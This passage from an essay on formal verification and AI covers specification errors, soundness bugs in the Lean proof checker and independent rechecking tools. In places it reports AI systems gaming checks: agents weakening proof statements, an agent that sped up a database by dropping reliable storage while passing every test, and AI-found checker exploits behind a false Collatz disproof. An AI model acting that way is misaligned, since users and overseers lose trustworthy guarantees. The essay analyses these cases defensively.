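The vancomycin proof has all three on a small scale: the equation for drug concentration, the safe maximum, and the combination of Marabou and Rocq.

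Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro went further in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), arguing that proof is the only path to controllable AI of human-level generality. They expected AI systems to write the proofs and simple programs to check them. They also suggested using AI to extract what a network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code that can be formally verified. Their expectation about writing and checking proofs has held up well, as Claude's proofs about open-source libraries show.

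Making proofs easier to produce does not provide a world model, however. Leahy and colleagues observe that designers cannot model aspects of an environment that nobody knows about. Even the vancomycin equation, which covers one drug in one body, is a simplification. An AI system that designs new drugs would need a world model covering molecules that nobody has made yet, and a system that advises a government would need to predict how millions of people respond to its policies.

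A world model learned from data can predict well on average and still be wrong where it matters. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026) reviews 163 works and concludes that predictive accuracy alone does not establish safety, because errors in observation, memory or prediction can lead to unsafe decisions and persist through later updates. Planning can make this worse, because a planner picks the actions with the best predicted results, and some predictions look good only because the model is wrong.

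Supporters can reply that a guarantee need not be absolute. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) compares quantitative bounds on risk with the standards for jet engines and nuclear reactors, which also rest on imperfect models. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that AI systems learn world models simple enough to analyse formally, with a measured error, and keep refining them. This is still mostly a research programme, and the Singapore Consensus acknowledges that current methods cannot give strong assurance about how the most advanced AI systems behave.

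It also lists narrower targets, including proofs about code that AI systems write and about the software that contains those systems. Most of the progress in 2026 has been in these areas. Proving that a library never crashes requires a description of a processor, which is much easier to write than a description of society.

Only very limited statements can yet be proved about a chatbot itself. One set of problems in the 2026 competition concerns users who ask a chatbot whether it is a robot. An existing language network converts each question into a short list of numbers, which defines a point in space. For each question in a dataset, the researchers generated rephrasings and drew the smallest box that contains all the resulting points. The solver must then prove that a small second network, with 128 rectified units, recognises every point in the box as that kind of question. Such a network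 could serve as a verified filter in front of a chatbot. The proof does not cover the language network that produces the numbers, and a new phrasing could fall outside every box. The proof also depends on someone deciding which sentences count as asking the same thing.

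## Who decides whether the specification is right?

A proof checker compares a proof with a formal statement and has no access to what anybody wanted the statement to mean. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, explains that Lean can confirm that a theorem has a valid proof but not that the theorem is the one its author had in mind. Even a two-line statement can differ from what its author meant.

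### Fermat's Last Theorem with zeros

According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematicians learning Lean, gives a version equivalent to this one:

```
def Fermat : Prop :=
  ∀ n : ℕ, 3 ≤ n → ∀ a b c : ℕ, a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n
```

- `def Fermat : Prop :=` gives a name to a statement. `Prop` is Lean's type of statements.
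- `∀ n : ℕ` means "for every natural number n".
- `3 ≤ n →` means "if n is at least 3, then".
- `∀ a b c : ℕ` means "for all natural numbers a, b and c".
- `a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n` means that aⁿ + bⁿ does not equal cⁿ.

The statement looks like the theorem, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the code anyway because the code only defines the statement without proving it. Adding the conditions a > 0 and b > 0 would fix the statement.

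People would soon notice this mistake, because nobody could prove the false statement. A mistake that makes a statement too easy is more dangerous, because the proof succeeds. Tolmach and Klaus cite an example from a 2026 study of programs that translate mathematics into Lean. The researchers gave a translator called Kimina the deliberately wrong claim that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. The right answer is 9 × 5 = 45. Kimina's translation made x a natural number, although the only x that works is about 1.46. This made the assumption 3^x = 5 impossible, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so Lean would accept a proof that the answer is 51. The researchers found similar silent changes in every specially trained translator they tested.

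The Xena post was a response to OpenAI's release of 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, many of them with Lean code. It suggests four questions for anyone judging a collection of Lean code, especially one that an AI system wrote. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* quotes all four, which are roughly:

1. Does the Lean statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove the theorem as stated?
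4. Does the code exploit a bug in Lean's proof checker?

A computer can do most of the work of answering the last three questions, though it may need to be a powerful one. When Anthropic asked the post's author to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, and he could compile the code only after the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores. Answering the first question requires someone who understands both the mathematics and Lean.

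OpenAI's release falls short most clearly on this question. Of the 290 results that came with Lean code, Xena Project counts about 38, roughly one in eight, whose code does not even state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main theorem, but a reader who sees Lean code attached to a paper can easily assume that it covers the main theorem.

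### The Navier–Stokes proof

A Lean proof can also establish exactly the right theorem while leaving the accompanying paper unchecked. In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* presented an AI-generated solution to a problem about fluid flow equations that had been open for roughly 90 years, showing that a smooth flow can break down in finite time. OpenAI published the proof both as a paper in ordinary mathematical prose and in Lean.

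In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue that the Lean proof gives no assurance that the prose proof is correct. They accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem, and they do not say that the prose proof is wrong. They dispute only whether the two proofs correspond.

Their argument starts from how AI systems usually translate a proof. The system writes a Lean proof with the prose as a guide, and revises it until Lean accepts it. Lean only tests whether the result proves the theorem. If the prose contains an error, a faithful translation will fail, so the system has to find another proof. Bastounis and colleagues demonstrated this with the claim that

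x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0 whenever x ≥ −1.

The claim is true, but the proof they gave ChatGPT relied on the wrong factorisation, (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the polynomial equals 1. When they asked ChatGPT to write this proof in Lean, it returned a valid proof that used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted the translation might conclude that the original proof was sound.

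They found subtler differences in the Navier–Stokes proof. A lemma in the paper controls the first m derivatives of one function using the first m + 4 derivatives of another, but the closest theorem in the Lean code needs m + 5, which makes it weaker. The weaker version is evidently enough, since Lean accepts the final result. An estimate involving the fluid's pressure also has a different bound and a different proof in Lean.

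A physicist who only wants to know whether smooth flows can break down can rely on the Lean proof if its statement is right. The statement is fairly easy to check using OpenAI's description of the code, which codekk's *NavierStokesAndEuler* reproduces. One of the two main results is that for every positive viscosity there are a smooth starting flow and a smooth outside force for which no smooth solution with bounded energy lasts forever. A mathematician who wants to reuse the paper's lemmas still needs referees.

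A drone's owner is in the physicist's position. She has no use for a prose proof, but she depends on the translation of the requirements into a formal statement, and that can go wrong in the same way. Bastounis and colleagues give an example in which the text quietly assumes that something exists. Let N be the least natural number n for which the equation

x + y − n = 0

has no solution in natural numbers, and let r = 1/(N + 1). The claim is that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. But N does not exist, because x = n and y = 0 always solve the equation. Lean accepts the claim all the same if the translator uses a library function that returns the least element of a set, because this function returns 0 when the set is empty.

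Conventions like this are convenient for mathematicians but can hide errors in a specification. Lean's library also gives 0 as the least upper bound of a set of real numbers that has no upper bound. Suppose an engineer specifies that the least upper bound of a drone's distances from its route, over a flight of unlimited length, is at most 5 metres. A drone that flew steadily away forever would satisfy the specification.

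Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can decide, for every definition like that of N, whether what it defines exists. They conclude that faithful translation is harder than any computational problem. This rules out a translator that handles every possible text correctly. It is much less of an obstacle for an engineer working on one specification, because she can usually prove that the quantities in it exist before she relies on them.

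### Two bugs in lean-zip

Software specifications also go wrong by omission. The verified version of zlib in which testers found a buffer overflow is called lean-zip, and AI agents wrote both the program and its proofs. In kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program correct; then I found a bug*, one of the main theorems is that for all data smaller than one gigabyte and every compression level,

decompress(compress(data, level)) = data.

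This is a good requirement, since people who compress a file expect to get it back later. But it isn't enough on its own, because a program that copies its input without compressing it also meets the requirement.

The blogger removed the theorems and documentation to hide that the code was verified, then had Claude attack it over a weekend. Claude ran 16 fuzz testers for about 19 hours, completing nearly 106 million runs. It found no memory errors in the verified code, which is strong evidence that the proofs and Lean's type system had prevented such errors. It did find two bugs outside the verified code.

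One bug was in the part of lean-zip that opens ZIP archives. An archive lists the size of each file it contains, and lean-zip requested that much memory without checking it against the archive's own size. A 156-byte archive that listed its contents as several exabytes (billions of gigabytes) crashed the program. The proofs covered compression and decompression, but nobody had written a theorem about opening archives.

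The other was the overflow in Lean's runtime. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + n bytes of memory, but it calculates with 64-bit numbers, which start again from zero at 2^64. If an archive claims a size of n = 2^64 − 1, the sum is

24 + 2^64 − 1 = 2^64 + 23,

which the computer stores as 23. The runtime then reserves 23 bytes and lets the program read far more than that into them.

Neither bug contradicts the theorem, so a programmer may fairly object to the blog post's title. A user whose program has crashed is unlikely to care, because for her the specification lacked a requirement such as "no archive can make the program request more memory than the computer has". Someone would have had to think of that requirement and decide what the program should do with an archive that contains false information. lean-zip's specification has changed along with the program. In the main theorem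 shown in a June presentation by Lean (2026), the caller chooses the maximum output size, which was previously fixed at one gigabyte.

Gaps in a specification matter more when an AI system is trying to improve the program, because an agent that searches hard for speed is likely to exploit them. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) describes how AI agents repeatedly rewrote lean-zip for speed, with Lean checking the proof after every change. In one benchmark, lean-zip compressed 212 megabytes in 4.57 seconds, compared with 5.77 seconds for a Rust version. The agents could try risky changes because Lean would catch any that broke the main theorem. But Lorica also recalls an agent that made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data reliably, and the result passed every test.

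### What counts as a safe car

Most people agree on what a compression program should do. But "the car is safe" has no agreed formal meaning, so the people who write the specification have to give it one.

They usually begin with a hazard analysis. Engineers list the ways in which the machine could hurt somebody, work out what could cause each one, and write a requirement to prevent it. For the MK30, one harm is that the drone falls on a person. A possible cause is that the motors stop in mid-air, and a cause of that is an altitude reading of zero at 200 feet. The requirement might be that the program cuts the motors only if two independent sensors detect the ground. Nothing guarantees that the list is complete, and Amazon learned about desert dust only by flying in the desert. Miller, Tribble and colleagues, in *Proving the Shalls*, write that incomplete, inaccurate and ambiguous requirements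 have troubled the software industry since it began. (The "shalls" are requirements in English, such as "the system shall disconnect the autopilot when the pilot presses the button".)

Some of a self-driving car's requirements come from traffic law. A speed limit of 50 km/h is easy to write as a formula. A rule that drivers must leave cyclists enough room needs a number, which some countries set at 1.5 metres and others leave to the driver's judgement. Other rules have exceptions that most drivers know without having read them. A car that provably never crosses a solid centre line will stay behind a broken-down van until the van is moved. Somebody has to specify when the car may cross the line and how strong the evidence must be that nothing is coming.

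Some requirements set one person's interests against another's. Suppose a car travelling at 10 m/s is passing a pedestrian who stands a metre from its path. The car reacts in a tenth of a second and brakes at 5 m/s², so it needs 11 metres to stop. If she steps out at 1.5 m/s when the car is 8 metres away, it hits her at about 20 km/h. At 5 m/s it would need only 3 metres and would stop well short of her, but the passengers would take twice as long to travel down the street.

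An engineer could write at least three specifications for this street:

- The car never hits a pedestrian, whatever she does. It then has to crawl past everyone on the pavement.
- The car never hits a pedestrian who stays on the pavement until the road is clear. It may then pass at full speed.
- The car never hits a pedestrian who gives at least one second's warning before stepping out, perhaps by turning towards the road.

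A manufacturer could prove that its car meets any of these specifications, and the proofs would be equally valid. Choosing between them means deciding how much to delay passengers to protect pedestrians who make mistakes, and children and drunk people make more mistakes than others. Pedestrians have no contract with the manufacturer that would let them object, which is a good reason for a public authority to make the choice, or at least for the company to publish it.

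### How aviation regulators use proofs

Aviation has had rules for software evidence for decades. The main standard is DO-178C, which the US standards organisation RTCA published in 2011. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) accepts it as one way, but not the only way, to show that airborne software meets the regulations. European guidance is closely aligned with it. The standard sets objectives for planning, developing and checking software, and describes the evidence needed to show that a company has met them. The objectives depend on the software's level, and the highest, Level A, is for software whose failure could be catastrophic. People assign the level through a safety assessment, so they have to judge how bad each failure would be before anyone proves that the software meets its specification.

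DO-333 supplements DO-178C for companies that use formal methods, modifying its objectives so that a proof can count as evidence. According to *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* (2011), a presentation of the draft, analysis can replace some testing, but some testing is always necessary. The presentation also states that a system model must be conservative. It may allow behaviour that the real software never shows, but it must include everything the real software can do. For instance, if an altitude reading can be off by 5 centimetres, a model that allows for 10 is conservative and one that allows for 2 is not.

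NASA's *DO-333 Case Studies* show what such evidence might look like for a flight guidance system with two channels. Darren Cofer, who also worked on the HACMS helicopter, and Steven Miller used a different method in each of three studies: theorem proving, model checking, and abstract interpretation, which analyses a program by calculating with ranges of values instead of individual ones. Each study produced evidence for some of the standard's objectives, but none was a complete certification.

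A company cannot rely on DO-333 alone. The FAA expects its certification plan to state which objectives apply to which components and how the company will satisfy all of them. The guidance states, "It is your responsibility to perform the planned activities", and the company must make its data available when the regulator asks. The regulator therefore receives a proof as part of an identifiable company's case, and that company cannot pass responsibility for an omission in the specification on to Rocq or Lean.

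The guidance also covers changes to software the FAA has already approved. The company must work out what each change affects and what it has to verify again. For the Pendleton update, that analysis would have had to cover whether the update could affect the decision to cut the motors. Somebody could still have given the wrong answer, but investigators would have had a record of who gave it and why.

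### Checking a specification

The simplest precaution is to keep the specification short and have it read by people who did not write the proof. The benchmark *Lean Eval* enforces this separation. Trusted authors write each problem's statement once, others submit proofs, and a tool called comparator decides whether a submission solves the problem. The Lean Language Reference recommends comparator for any proof that might be malicious, including AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed.

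But short statements can rest on long definitions. In 2026 the company Axiom produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The statement is only a few lines long, but the blog Xena Project estimates that a reader would need about 5,600 lines of definitions to understand it. Its author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the definitions carefully. A Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry when the code was written, needs more than 10,000 lines. Definitions get shorter when they can draw on a library that experts have already checked. Such a library exists for much of mathematics, but there is no comparable one that defines pedestrians.

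Engineers can also test a specification. Trying small numbers in the faulty version of Fermat's theorem reveals the error on the first attempt, at a = b = c = 0. Another way is to invent a bad program and check whether the specification excludes it. The program that only copies files would expose the weakness in lean-zip's theorem, and a drone that never takes off would expose the weakness in the rule about propellers. If the specification includes a system model that can run, Tolmach and Klaus recommend running it alongside the real program on the same random inputs. They report that the descriptions leading AI models wrote of real systems scored nearly 100% for correct syntax but only about 46% for agreement with the actual code. All these tests depend on somebody recognising a wrong answer, and they cover only the cases somebody tries.

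An engineer can check a specification by proving that it has the consequences she expects, and such a proof can cover infinitely many cases. She can try to prove that at least one situation satisfies all the assumptions, an attempt that would have failed at once for 3^x = 5 with x a natural number. She can also prove that a car that obeys every rule can still get past a parked van. For the finite simple groups, Xena Project considers the proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. The theorem gives a complete list, so an error in defining one of the groups would probably have made it false and impossible to prove. This reasoning doesn't work for a simple limit, such as a drone's maximum speed, because typing 200 instead of 20 only makes the theorem easier to prove.

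A second person could catch that error by writing their own specification from the same English requirements and then trying to prove that the two versions are equivalent. Suppose the requirement is that a drone stays within 5 metres of its route. One person measures the distance horizontally, while the other includes height. The proof fails because a drone that is 4 metres to the side and 4 metres too high meets the first specification but violates the second, which puts it about 5.7 metres from the route. The failure reveals an ambiguity that neither person had noticed. But if the English requirement is wrong, both specifications will probably repeat the error. The two people may also make the same mistakes, as the programmers in Knight and Leveson's experiment did, and two copies of one AI system are even less independent than two people.

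AI systems can now draft specifications as well as proofs. For the Signal proofs, Chaudhuri and colleagues gave these jobs to different agents, and the agents writing proofs could prove only the approved version of the specification. This separation is important because, as Tolmach and Klaus point out, an agent rewarded for finishing a proof has an incentive to weaken the statement it has to prove. Lorica reports a similar division at Microsoft, where AI helps build the proofs for the cryptographic library SymCrypt, but experts remain responsible for the important specifications and assumptions.

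The drafts still need a careful human reader. Tolmach and Klaus cite one agent that got 89.5% of graduate-level statements to compile in Lean but produced faithful versions of only 60.5%. Having a second AI system review the drafts helps, but in another study AI reviewers missed a quarter of the faults in AI-written program specifications. In 2026 Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, relying mainly on AI reviewers. Jack McCarthy, a Lean user quoted by Bastounis and colleagues, examined one of the books. Meta reported translating 56% of that book's target statements, but he could not find a single translation without a fatal error.

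McCarthy could see the errors because he knew both the mathematics and Lean, but few people know both road safety and Lean. An AI system can translate a formal specification back into English for a road-safety expert, but Bastounis and colleagues point out that somebody then has to check the translation. It is probably safer to ask the expert about particular cases, such as a pedestrian who steps out when the car is 8 metres away, and compare her answers with what the specification allows.

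## What if the proof checker is wrong?

Even a perfect specification gives no protection if the proof checker accepts a bad proof. A soundness bug lets a checker accept a proof of a false statement. Anything follows from a false statement, so one such bug is enough to undermine every guarantee. For example, the checker could then accept a proof that an unsafe speed clamp obeys its limit.

Soundness bugs are rare. Carneiro (2024) writes in *Lean4Lean* that nobody reported one in Lean 3's checker during its entire release history. Lean 4 was an almost complete rewrite. Its developers kept the old checker but added features to make it faster, such as arithmetic on very large numbers, and introduced some soundness bugs in the process. The rewrite also made the existing independent checkers unusable. Carneiro calls this a cautionary tale and lists three remedies, all of which Lean's developers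 needed in 2026: testing, independent reimplementation and formal verification.

### The Collatz disproof

In December 2025 Jason Rute warned in the Lean community's chat archive that an AI system might make a bad proof look believable by exploiting quirks of Lean, possibly including a true soundness bug, though he said this had been rare so far. In 2026 people began using AI systems to search for such bugs. These searches, including one by Tristan Stérin, found soundness bugs in Rocq and Lean. Patrick Hulin found one in Lean with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the developers fixed it on July 22, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026). An attacker could exploit it only by running a malicious program in the same process as the checker, and such a program already had more direct ways to get a bad proof accepted.

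Three days later Ramana Kumar published a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, which he had produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Mathematicians have tried to prove the conjecture for nearly a century. Lean's checker accepted the disproof, as did a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker that Chris Bailey wrote in the programming language Rust.

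The disproof was invalid, and two unrelated bugs let it pass. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, by Lean's chief architect, Leonardo de Moura (2026), describes both. The bug in Lean's own checker involved nested data types, such as a tree in which each branch holds a list of smaller trees. The checker translates a nested type into a simpler auxiliary type. The translation dropped any parameter that the original type's data didn't use, so the checker never examined the expression supplied for that parameter. Nanoda did examine it, but the old version failed to check a type name when a proof took one component out of a larger structure. The disproof used an expression that the old nanoda wrongly accepted and put it where Lean's checker would not examine it.

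On July 28 Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a false statement and reported it. The developers had a fix an hour later and released a corrected version the same day. Jeremy Chen had independently reported the nanoda bug, and it was fixed a week before the Lean report. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but he can't rule out that the AI system had seen Chen's report.

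De Moura concluded that checking a proof with an independent checker still works, since the disproof needed a separate bug in each, but that users need current versions of both. A second checker helps guard against accidents, because a faulty proof is unlikely to trigger unrelated bugs in both checkers by chance. But an attacker who knows one bug in each can exploit both in a single file. Against such an attacker, the second checker only adds the work of finding a second bug, and AI systems have made that much easier.

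### The August bugs

Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used the company's internal AI systems to help Lean's developers look for more bugs. *Lean 4.33.1* (Lean Language Reference, August 21, 2026) describes several bugs that could lead to false proofs. The table also includes the Collatz bug for comparison.

| Fault | Effect on other checkers |
|---|---|
| Unexamined parameter (Collatz) | An old nanoda accepted the proof because of a different bug |
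| Equality answers that depended on earlier questions | nanoda rejected both false proofs |
| Failure to recognise a statement | nanoda also accepted the false proof |
| Overflowing counter in Lean's runtime | nanoda was not affected |
| Errors in old versions of an arithmetic library | Checkers that don't use the library catch the false results |

The equality bug is strange because each answer was correct. When the checker tests whether two expressions are equal by calculation, it is allowed to give up, so it may confirm that a = b and b = c but fail to confirm that a = c. To save time, the checker stored confirmed equalities in groups. Whether it confirmed a = c therefore depended on whether it had already confirmed the other two. OpenAI's AI agent produced two false proofs that exploited this inconsistency.

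The third bug let programs extract data from a proof, which Lean forbids because it treats all proofs of a statement as equal. To enforce this rule, the checker has to recognise which types are statements, and it failed to do so in some unusual cases. The false proof that exploited this also passed nanoda, although the developers believe that lean4lean, Carneiro's independent checker, did not have the bug. Knight and Leveson's programmers also made mistakes on the same inputs while working separately, so a shared weakness in two checkers written in different programming languages is not surprising.

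Engineers who write proofs in the usual way are very unlikely to trigger one of these bugs by accident. The Collatz bug, for example, could be triggered only by a program that sent a definition directly to the checker, because the part of Lean that reads ordinary source code would have caught the error. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless somebody asked it to, and he dismisses the reported exceptions as publicity stunts. People who receive proofs from strangers, or from AI agents under strong pressure to finish, therefore have the most reason to worry.

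### Rechecking in a sandbox

After the Collatz episode, some people suggested restricting the programs that users can run inside Lean, so that nobody could send the checker a malformed definition. De Moura calls this misguided. An attacker could write Lean's compiled files directly, or alter the computer's memory, without using the restricted features. The checker has to run in a separate process and reject bad definitions itself.

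A new command, `lake check`, makes this easy. It exports a finished development and rechecks it with a copy of the official checker without the rest of Lean. By default, all of this runs inside a sandbox, which isolates it from the rest of the computer. According to Lean's release notes, some soundness bugs need a malicious program in the same process, so checking the exported proof separately prevents the attack. Other bugs survive the export, and the user needs a different checker to catch them.

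For those, `lake check --paranoid` also runs nanoda, lean4lean and two new checkers called con-leche and con-ron. It adds a version of the official checker that stops when it detects corrupted memory, whereas the ordinary version might silently give a wrong answer. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public collection of checkers, now has 36.

Rechecking gets harder as proofs grow. One Lean project has more than 50 million lines, which makes it far larger than Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, De Moura (2026) admits that the current method of running independent checkers does not scale to projects this large. Lean's developers are working on a way to check only what has changed.

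### A checker with a proof of its own

Breitner thought the real solution was a checker proven never to accept a false statement. Carneiro had been working on such a proof for lean4lean for years, but it did not yet cover the part of Lean with the Collatz bug. He had adapted that part of lean4lean's code from the official checker, so it had the same bug. De Moura thinks completing the proof would have exposed the bug.

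On July 30 Breitner asked Claude to modify the proof checker nanoda so that it would justify every step it took in a simpler logical system based on set theory. This would not prove the checker correct in general, but any particular proof it accepted would be safe. After a few weeks the modified checker could handle a large part of Lean's mathematics library, but the justifications took so much extra bookkeeping that he gave up on the approach.

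Con-leche avoids that drawback because its proof covers every possible input in advance. Claude wrote both the checker and the proof in Lean, under what de Moura calls heavy supervision by Breitner. Con-leche executes 31% fewer instructions than the official checker and checks Lean's entire mathematics library, about 2.5 million lines, in about 100 seconds. In November 2026, Alpöge published an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about the distribution of prime numbers, and the people who rushed to check it used con-leche.

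The proof about con-leche interprets Lean's types as sets. Write [A] for the set that stands for the type A, and [p] for the object that stands for the expression p. A true statement becomes a set with one element, and a false statement becomes the empty set. The central claim is roughly this:

if con-leche accepts p as a proof of A, then [p] ∈ [A].

Suppose somebody submits a supposed proof p of 21 ≤ 20. The statement is false, so [21 ≤ 20] is the empty set. If con-leche accepted p, then [p] would be an element of the empty set, which is impossible. The argument doesn't depend on how p was constructed, so it covers every trick an attacker might try, including ones nobody has thought of. It also rules out any bug in con-leche that would let a proof of a false statement through.

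### What the consistency proof assumes

The proof assumes that the set theory behind this interpretation is free of contradictions. The interpretation follows Carneiro's earlier one for Lean's logic. Bresolin and Mamino's *Reflections on Trusting Lean* describes the set theory it needs as ZFC, the standard axioms of modern mathematics, plus the assumption that there are infinitely many inaccessible cardinals. An inaccessible cardinal is an infinite size so large that the sets below it together satisfy all the axioms of ZFC. Any one Lean proof needs only finitely many of these cardinals.

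A proof with no such assumption would be more satisfying, but Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules it out. According to the theorem, a consistent logical system cannot prove its own consistency if it can express ordinary arithmetic and a computer can check its proofs. In outline, Gödel's argument has four steps. Let T be the system, and let G be a sentence that is true exactly when T has no proof of G. Gödel showed how to construct such a sentence.

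1. Suppose T proves G. Since a computer can check the proof, T can also prove that the proof exists. But that contradicts G, so T is inconsistent.
2. Therefore, if T is consistent, it has no proof of G, and G is true.
3. T can carry out this reasoning itself, so T proves "if T is consistent, then G".
4. If T could also prove that T is consistent, it could combine the two and prove G. By the first step, it would then be inconsistent.

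Con-leche is meant to accept every valid Lean proof. If Lean's logic could prove, without any assumption, that con-leche never accepts a false statement, it could also prove its own consistency, and by Gödel's theorem it would then be inconsistent. Such a proof would be poor evidence anyway, because an inconsistent system can prove anything, including its own consistency.

The assumption can't be much weaker, either. Carneiro (2026), in *CIC + EM ⊢ Con(ZF)*, uses only a small part of Lean's logic to prove that ZF, which is ZFC without the axiom of choice, is consistent. If ZF could prove that Lean's logic is consistent, it could use Carneiro's result to prove its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out. So a sceptic who accepts only ZF can't prove that Lean's logic is consistent. Other proof assistants have the same problem. Benzmüller and Kirchner (2026), in *HOL in HOL over a set-theoretic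 universe*, used Isabelle to prove that a version of higher-order logic is consistent, but they had to add axioms from set theory, and they call the guarantee relative.

Most mathematicians would readily accept this assumption. Nobody has found a contradiction in ZFC in about a century of heavy use, and finding one would cause far more serious problems than a faulty drone certificate.

A consistent system can still prove false theorems. Bresolin and Mamino give the example of ZFC with an added axiom stating that ZFC is inconsistent. If ZFC is consistent, so is this system, even though the added axiom is false. They rule out this problem in Lean for statements of second-order arithmetic, a large class of statements about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. Lean can prove such a statement exactly when ZFC with infinitely many inaccessible cardinals can. This class includes the twin prime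 conjecture and the claim that the speed clamp never outputs more than 20.

Carneiro's experience shows why a proof about a checker needs to be machine-checked. While working on lean4lean, he found an error in a technical lemma in his earlier written proof about Lean's logic. The main consistency result still held because it could be proved another way. Lean's official checker has checked the proof about con-leche, which is slightly circular, since con-leche was written because of doubts about the official checker. If a bug in the official checker had let through a mistake in that proof, the proof would guarantee nothing. However, other checkers can check the same proof, and they are unlikely to all accept the same mistake by accident.

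The proof is about con-leche's algorithm, but the computer runs a compiled program. A fault in Lean's compiler, its runtime or its library for very large numbers could still make con-leche accept a false proof. The August release fixed a fault of this kind. Lean's runtime counts how many parts of a program are using each object, so that it can free the object's memory when no part needs it. On a computer with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, an attacker could make a 32-bit counter overflow. The official checker would then free memory that was still in use, which the attacker could exploit to get a false proof accepted.

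Con-ron, a Rust translation of con-leche, guards against such faults. Breitner used AI to write the translation, then used Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust programs in Lean, to prove that it follows con-leche's checking algorithm. Both checkers could still accept a false proof if Lean's compiler or runtime and Rust's had matching faults, but de Moura considers that very unlikely. Con-ron offers less protection against an error in the statement of the consistency theorem, because its own guarantee depends on the same theorem.

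In September the security company Trail of Bits found another kind of fault while using GPT-5.6 to review code. Its *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) includes a screenshot of Lean 4.33.1 displaying blue checkmarks beside a very short, meaningless proof of the theorem. The cause was a mistake in Lean's low-level function for extracting part of a text. The company stresses that this was not a soundness bug in the checker, but the checkmarks would still have misled a user who relied on them.

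### Should proofs be stored?

The Collatz episode revived an old argument about how to build a proof assistant. Lean stores every proof in full so that independent programs can recheck it, in keeping with the de Bruijn criterion. Isabelle and its relatives follow a different design, named LCF after a proof assistant from the 1970s. An LCF system has a special type for theorems, and the programming language's type checker ensures that only a small protected core can create values of that type. The core provides one function for each rule of the logic, and the rest of the system can call these functions in any order. For instance, one function takes the theorems "if p then q" and "p" and returns the theorem "q". Once the system has a theorem, it can discard the steps that led to it.

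Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, thinks that storing proofs is a waste. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), he compares it to towing a spare car everywhere in case the first one breaks down. In the Collatz case, the proof assistant's own checker failed, and so did the independent one. Paulson writes that he knows of no case in which an independent checker caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's own checker had missed.

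His other argument is about what belongs in the core. Bertrand Russell wrote that postulating what one wants has "the advantages of theft over honest toil". In Paulson's view, Lean and Rocq postulate too much. They build complicated features such as nested data types and pattern matching into their checkers, where any mistake can lead to a contradiction. In Isabelle, programmers construct the same features from a few simple axioms. The work is so tedious that Paulson compares it to breaking rocks, but because the results lie outside the core, they cannot introduce contradictions. He recommends HOL Light or HOL4 to anyone whose main concern is soundness. The ultimate choice, he adds, is Candle, a verified version of HOL Light. (He admits that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too, though fewer than some other systems.)

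De Moura argues for storing proofs because this separates the checker from everything that helped produce the proof. A recipient can take the file to another computer and run a checker that shares no code with Lean. In an LCF system, she usually has to run the sender's proof script alongside the protected core, so the core is protected only if the script can't tamper with memory. Rocq does store proofs, but it has a similar weakness while it is running. In a forum discussion titled *How can Coq accept an unsound proof if the kernel is correct?*, one contributor explains that bugs in tactics are acceptable as long as they don't corrupt memory, but a user can corrupt Rocq's memory, "at which points all bets are off".

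Paulson's claim about independent checkers, published on July 30, was soon out of date. Two days later, de Moura reported that OpenAI's search had found more programming mistakes in the official checker and that nanoda caught all of them. Nanoda also caught both of the false proofs that exploited the equality bug in August. These were deliberate tests, so they show that an independent checker often catches errors the official one misses, but not that it has exposed a false theorem someone believed.

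Paulson's argument about the core has held up better. The Collatz bug was in the code for nested data types, as he had heard, and Lean's developers now want simpler checkers themselves. Breitner abandoned his experiment, but it led him to write a tool that constructs any of Lean's data types from five basic ones, with proofs that the results behave correctly. This is what Paulson means by honest toil, and it works on a system that stores its proofs. A system can therefore have a small core and still store proofs, and someone who receives proofs from strangers has good reason to want both.

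### Reasons to believe a checked proof

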